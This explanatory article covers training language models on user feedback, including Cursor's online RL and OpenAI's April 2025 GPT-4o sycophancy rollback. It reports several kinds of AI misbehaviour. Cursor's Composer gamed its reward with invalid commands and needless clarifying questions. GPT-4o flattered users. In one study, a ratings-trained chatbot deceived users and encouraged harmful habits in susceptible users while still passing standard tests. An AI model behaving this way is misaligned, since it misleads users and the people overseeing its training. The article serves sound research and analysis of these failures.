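Rewriting answers takes extra computation, and pairing whole answers doesn't directly show which words were at fault. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) avoids both problems with *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from the predictions it makes after seeing more information.

In their example, a user wants a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only YES or NO. The researchers put this complaint into the prompt as a hint and measure how probable the assistant would now find each token of its original answer. The credit for token i is

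Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

where x is the conversation before the answer, yᵢ is the token and o is the user's next message. Suppose the assistant originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60%, and gives it 2% with the hint. The comma's credit is log(0.02 / 0.6) = −3.4, so training makes it much less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 80% to 90%, its credit is +0.12. The complaint therefore counts against the unwanted explanation and not against the correct answer, whereas a thumbs down would have counted against both.

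The method doesn't need a reward model or a program to find feedback. If the user changes the subject by asking what 27 times 4 is, the hint barely affects the probabilities of the earlier answer, so the credits are close to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 13.7% to 16.2% on creative writing in Arena-Hard. The method helped only slightly with randomly chosen conversations. Qwen3-8B then gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.3 on creative writing, and lost 0.6 on hard prompts.

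This kind of training can also adapt a model to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual and simple summaries, the adapted model beat the original more than 85% of the time after only 50 interactions. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model's behavior soon reversed too. One language model both played the user and judged the summaries. Real people's preferences are less consistent, so they could be much harder to learn.

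*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) adds a running set of hypotheses about what the user prefers. The model sees these hypotheses with or without the hint, but sees the next message only in the hint. The hypotheses make the lesson easier to learn because they give the model some basis for predicting that this user will want, say, a shorter answer.

Self-distillation does not solve the problem of praise for harmful replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a reasonable request from an attempt to manipulate the model. They suggest including in the hint some principles for interpreting feedback, but did not test this.

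### Accepted and rejected code at Cursor

Cursor Tab's signal is as simple as a heart reaction, but programmers give it as they work. They either press Tab to accept a suggested edit or carry on without it, so nearly every suggestion gets feedback, and accepting one changes the code.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can also teach the model when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

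0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The real reward also depends on the size of the edit and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

A policy gradient needs suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions to users throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the results takes an hour and a half to two hours. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was almost entirely that they saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

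Pressing Tab to accept an edit measures usefulness more directly than adding a heart does, because the programmer has to work with the resulting code. It doesn't prove that the code works, since a programmer can accept an edit and delete it a minute later, or keep a bug without noticing.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, by turning users' responses into rewards. The system can produce a new version about every five hours. In live tests, the agent's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The researchers give no margins of error for these modest gains.

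Composer also found ways to raise its reward without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a software tool. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Later, Composer began asking too many clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its reward penalized bad edits and it could avoid the penalty by not writing code. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, had learned to ask too few questions because its reward favored ending the conversation.

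Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, with users responding less often but judging finished work instead of single edits. Each judgment would then be more informative, but training would have to divide the credit or blame among many more decisions.

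## The April 2025 ChatGPT update and its thumbs-up signal

Meta's chatbot said goodbye too often after training on heart reactions, but only people in a live test saw this. In the same spring, OpenAI released to all ChatGPT users a version of GPT-4o trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published two accounts of what had gone wrong, which are the best evidence available but leave out most of the numbers.

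### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

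VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how ChatGPT praised almost any idea, however impractical or harmful. In one widely shared exchange, a user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift, and ChatGPT called the plan genius and suggested investing $30,000. The AI researcher Connor Leahy said that strangers were suddenly emailing him at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" as usual. OpenAI was more worried about replies that validated people's doubts, fueled their anger or urged them to act on impulse.

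### How small additions can change the winner

OpenAI trains its chat models with many weighted reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

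In an invented example, a user wants to quit their job and put their savings into a friend's restaurant. One reply explains the risks, and the other calls the plan brave and brilliant. The primary reward is 0.80 for the candid reply and 0.60 for the flattering one. Users give a thumbs up to 30% of candid replies and 90% of flattering ones, and the developer adds 0.25 times this rate to each reply's score. A second new signal, for warmth, adds 0.10 to the flattering reply's score.

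| Rewards used | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Primary reward and ratings | 0.875 | 0.825 |
| Primary reward and warmth | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| All three | 0.875 | 0.925 |

The candid reply still scores higher if the developer tests either addition alone, but it scores lower when both are present. The primary reward for the candid reply is still 0.20 higher. Any weight above one third on the ratings would have reversed the result even without the warmth signal.

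Even a small reward advantage can change a model's behavior a great deal. If the starting model writes these two replies equally often and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, perfectly optimized training would make the model write the flattering reply about 12% of the time under the primary reward alone, and about 62% of the time under all three.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. If the starting model agrees with probability p, mild training changes that probability by about

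p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Agreement becomes more common whenever agreeing replies earn more on average. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time but only about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time, so a model that is sure of the right answer hardly changes. A biased reward should therefore do more damage to advice about quitting a job than to simple arithmetic.

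### How much OpenAI blamed on the ratings

Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the weight of the ratings or identifies the primary signal. The first says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second says only that user feedback can favor agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* goes further, saying that OpenAI weighted user satisfaction more heavily and that the system learned to optimize for pleasing the customer immediately. That may be right, but OpenAI did not report a test that removed only the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery they caused.

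OpenAI also said it had seen memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use facts from a person's earlier conversations, make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) have since found a broad effect in a controlled test. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

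A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text did not cause the effect. The effect was weaker when a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message. The users were invented and their profiles were tidier than real memories, but the result makes OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible.

### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, had experts try the model, checked its safety and gave it to a small number of users. For this update, the automated test results looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk.

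The trial with users was not an independent check on the new reward, because its measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model trained partly to earn thumbs up should do well on such measures whether or not its advice has improved.

Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though their concerns were more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favorable numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

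### Manipulation learned from simulated ratings

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training on user ratings could produce much worse behavior than flattery. They used a version of KTO, a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad rather than pairs of replies. In each round, they had a chatbot talk with simulated users, then trained it on the conversations with especially high or low ratings. They used the newly trained chatbot in the next round.

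The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the tests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and gave the ratings, except that GPT-4o-mini rated the replies to users who were unsure about trying something harmful. The researchers created about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

| Situation | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
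|---|---|---|
| A user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

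Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. For the conversations about temptation, Williams and colleagues later made only some users susceptible. The background notes described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could still identify them when the notes did not say they were gullible.

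A hypothetical example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose harmful encouragement raises the rating by 0.5 with a susceptible user and lowers it by 0.5 with anyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.48, while encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it by 0.01. The chatbot gets the highest average rating by identifying susceptible users and encouraging only them, but this barely changes the average.

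Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply. A user's messages and stored memories can reveal a lot about how that user will rate it.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed in safety training data, up to three quarters of the total, which did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, and none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming false success, but it learned to steer people away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter was worse at recognizing this as harmful.

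Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores matched the original's. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behavior. Good results on general tests, like those OpenAI had before its April release, are therefore weak evidence that training on ratings did no harm.

The researchers set up the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment is evidence of what training does with exploitable ratings, but it can't show how many real people would give such ratings. They call the third situation unrealistic because the harmful choice always turned out well for the user. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on longer ones was too unstable to show whether the problem gets worse.

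### Whether people really reward flattery

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this preference in three sets of human judgments. In each comparison, an AI judge measured how much each of the two replies agreed with the user. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the reply that agreed more, minus the percentage in which they chose the one that agreed less.

| Who compared the replies | All claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
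|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries, for a project on diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. This counts against the idea that people always reward flattery. But visitors to Chatbot Arena, who judge replies to their own messages much as ChatGPT's users do, clearly favored agreement on moral and personal questions where the user was wrong. The researchers did not train a model on these judgments, and Chatbot Arena's votes are not thumbs ratings, so the comparison with ChatGPT is approximate.

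Stanford researchers found a similar problem with trust in an experiment published in *Science* in March 2026. The experiment involved 2,405 people, according to Lee (2026) in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the study. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people were more certain that they were right in a conflict and less willing to apologize. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

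This is a problem for a remedy OpenAI proposed in its first account, which was to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction weeks later would catch some bad advice, such as a recommendation to invest in a restaurant that had failed by then. But if people are happy to return to a chatbot that flatters them, the later measure will still reward flattery.

### What OpenAI changed

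OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior or personality problems block a release, even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to experts' impressions, test some models with volunteers first, and announce even small updates.

It changed the training too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, describes scoring replies for sycophancy in conversations like those on ChatGPT and using the score as a reward. Lower scores are better:

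| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early tests with real users, GPT-5's fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying users. The comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to reduce a sycophancy score, so a similar score may overstate the improvement, and an outside test would be more convincing.

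In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 again, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations and introduces tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

The outside evidence from 2026 is less encouraging, though little of it is about OpenAI alone. GPT-5.2 was one of the 14 models that more often agreed inappropriately when given a user profile. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study that tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 known quirks. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, but the tendency to agree with users had grown stronger. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* covers users' complaints in September 2026 that ChatGPT flattered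 as much as ever, although the reporter's own five tests did not support the complaints.

In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic reports finding sycophancy in 9% of real conversations where people sought personal guidance from its chatbot, Claude. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. These figures suggest that an average can hide a much higher rate on subjects where advice is hard to check. They can't show which company's chatbot flatters more, because Anthropic's classifier and OpenAI's score measure different things.

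### Should ratings stay in the reward?

The best argument for using ratings is that users notice things other judges miss. A user knows whether a reply answered the question they had in mind, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by contrast, an AI judge often failed to prefer answers that had fixed a user's complaint. Ratings also cost almost nothing to collect.

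Ryan Lowe, who helped create InstructGPT and has since left OpenAI, welcomed the company's second explanation but called including thumbs-up data at all risky. "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong," he wrote. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, said the way the company trained on user feedback would inevitably cause similar incidents. Williams and colleagues also oppose optimizing chatbots for user feedback, though they expect companies to keep doing it for commercial reasons.

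A thumbs-down is easier to defend as a training signal than a thumbs-up, because it often points to a specific fault. But some people press it when a chatbot correctly tells them they are wrong. A reviewer who reads the conversation first can keep a complaint about a wrong train time and discard one about correct but unwelcome advice. An automatic reward penalizes both replies. Reviewing takes more work, but it keeps much of what makes ratings useful and removes most of the incentive to flatter.

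Another option is to keep the ratings but offset their tendency to reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, and OpenAI's sycophancy score for GPT-5 has a similar purpose. Either approach needs a judge that can tell deserved agreement from flattery, and AI judges have biases of their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose rubrics emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favored the opposite values. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. But they had Claude Opus write the rubrics from instructions that did not mention sycophancy, and some of the rubrics still rewarded agreement. The social harmony rubric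 favored avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

OpenAI continued to learn from users. When it launched GPT-5, ChatGPT had a router that chose between the fast model and the reasoning model for each message. OpenAI trained the router on signals that included users' preferences, how often they switched models, and measured correctness. Training the router this way could lead it to choose the more flattering of the two models, but could not teach either model a new way to flatter.
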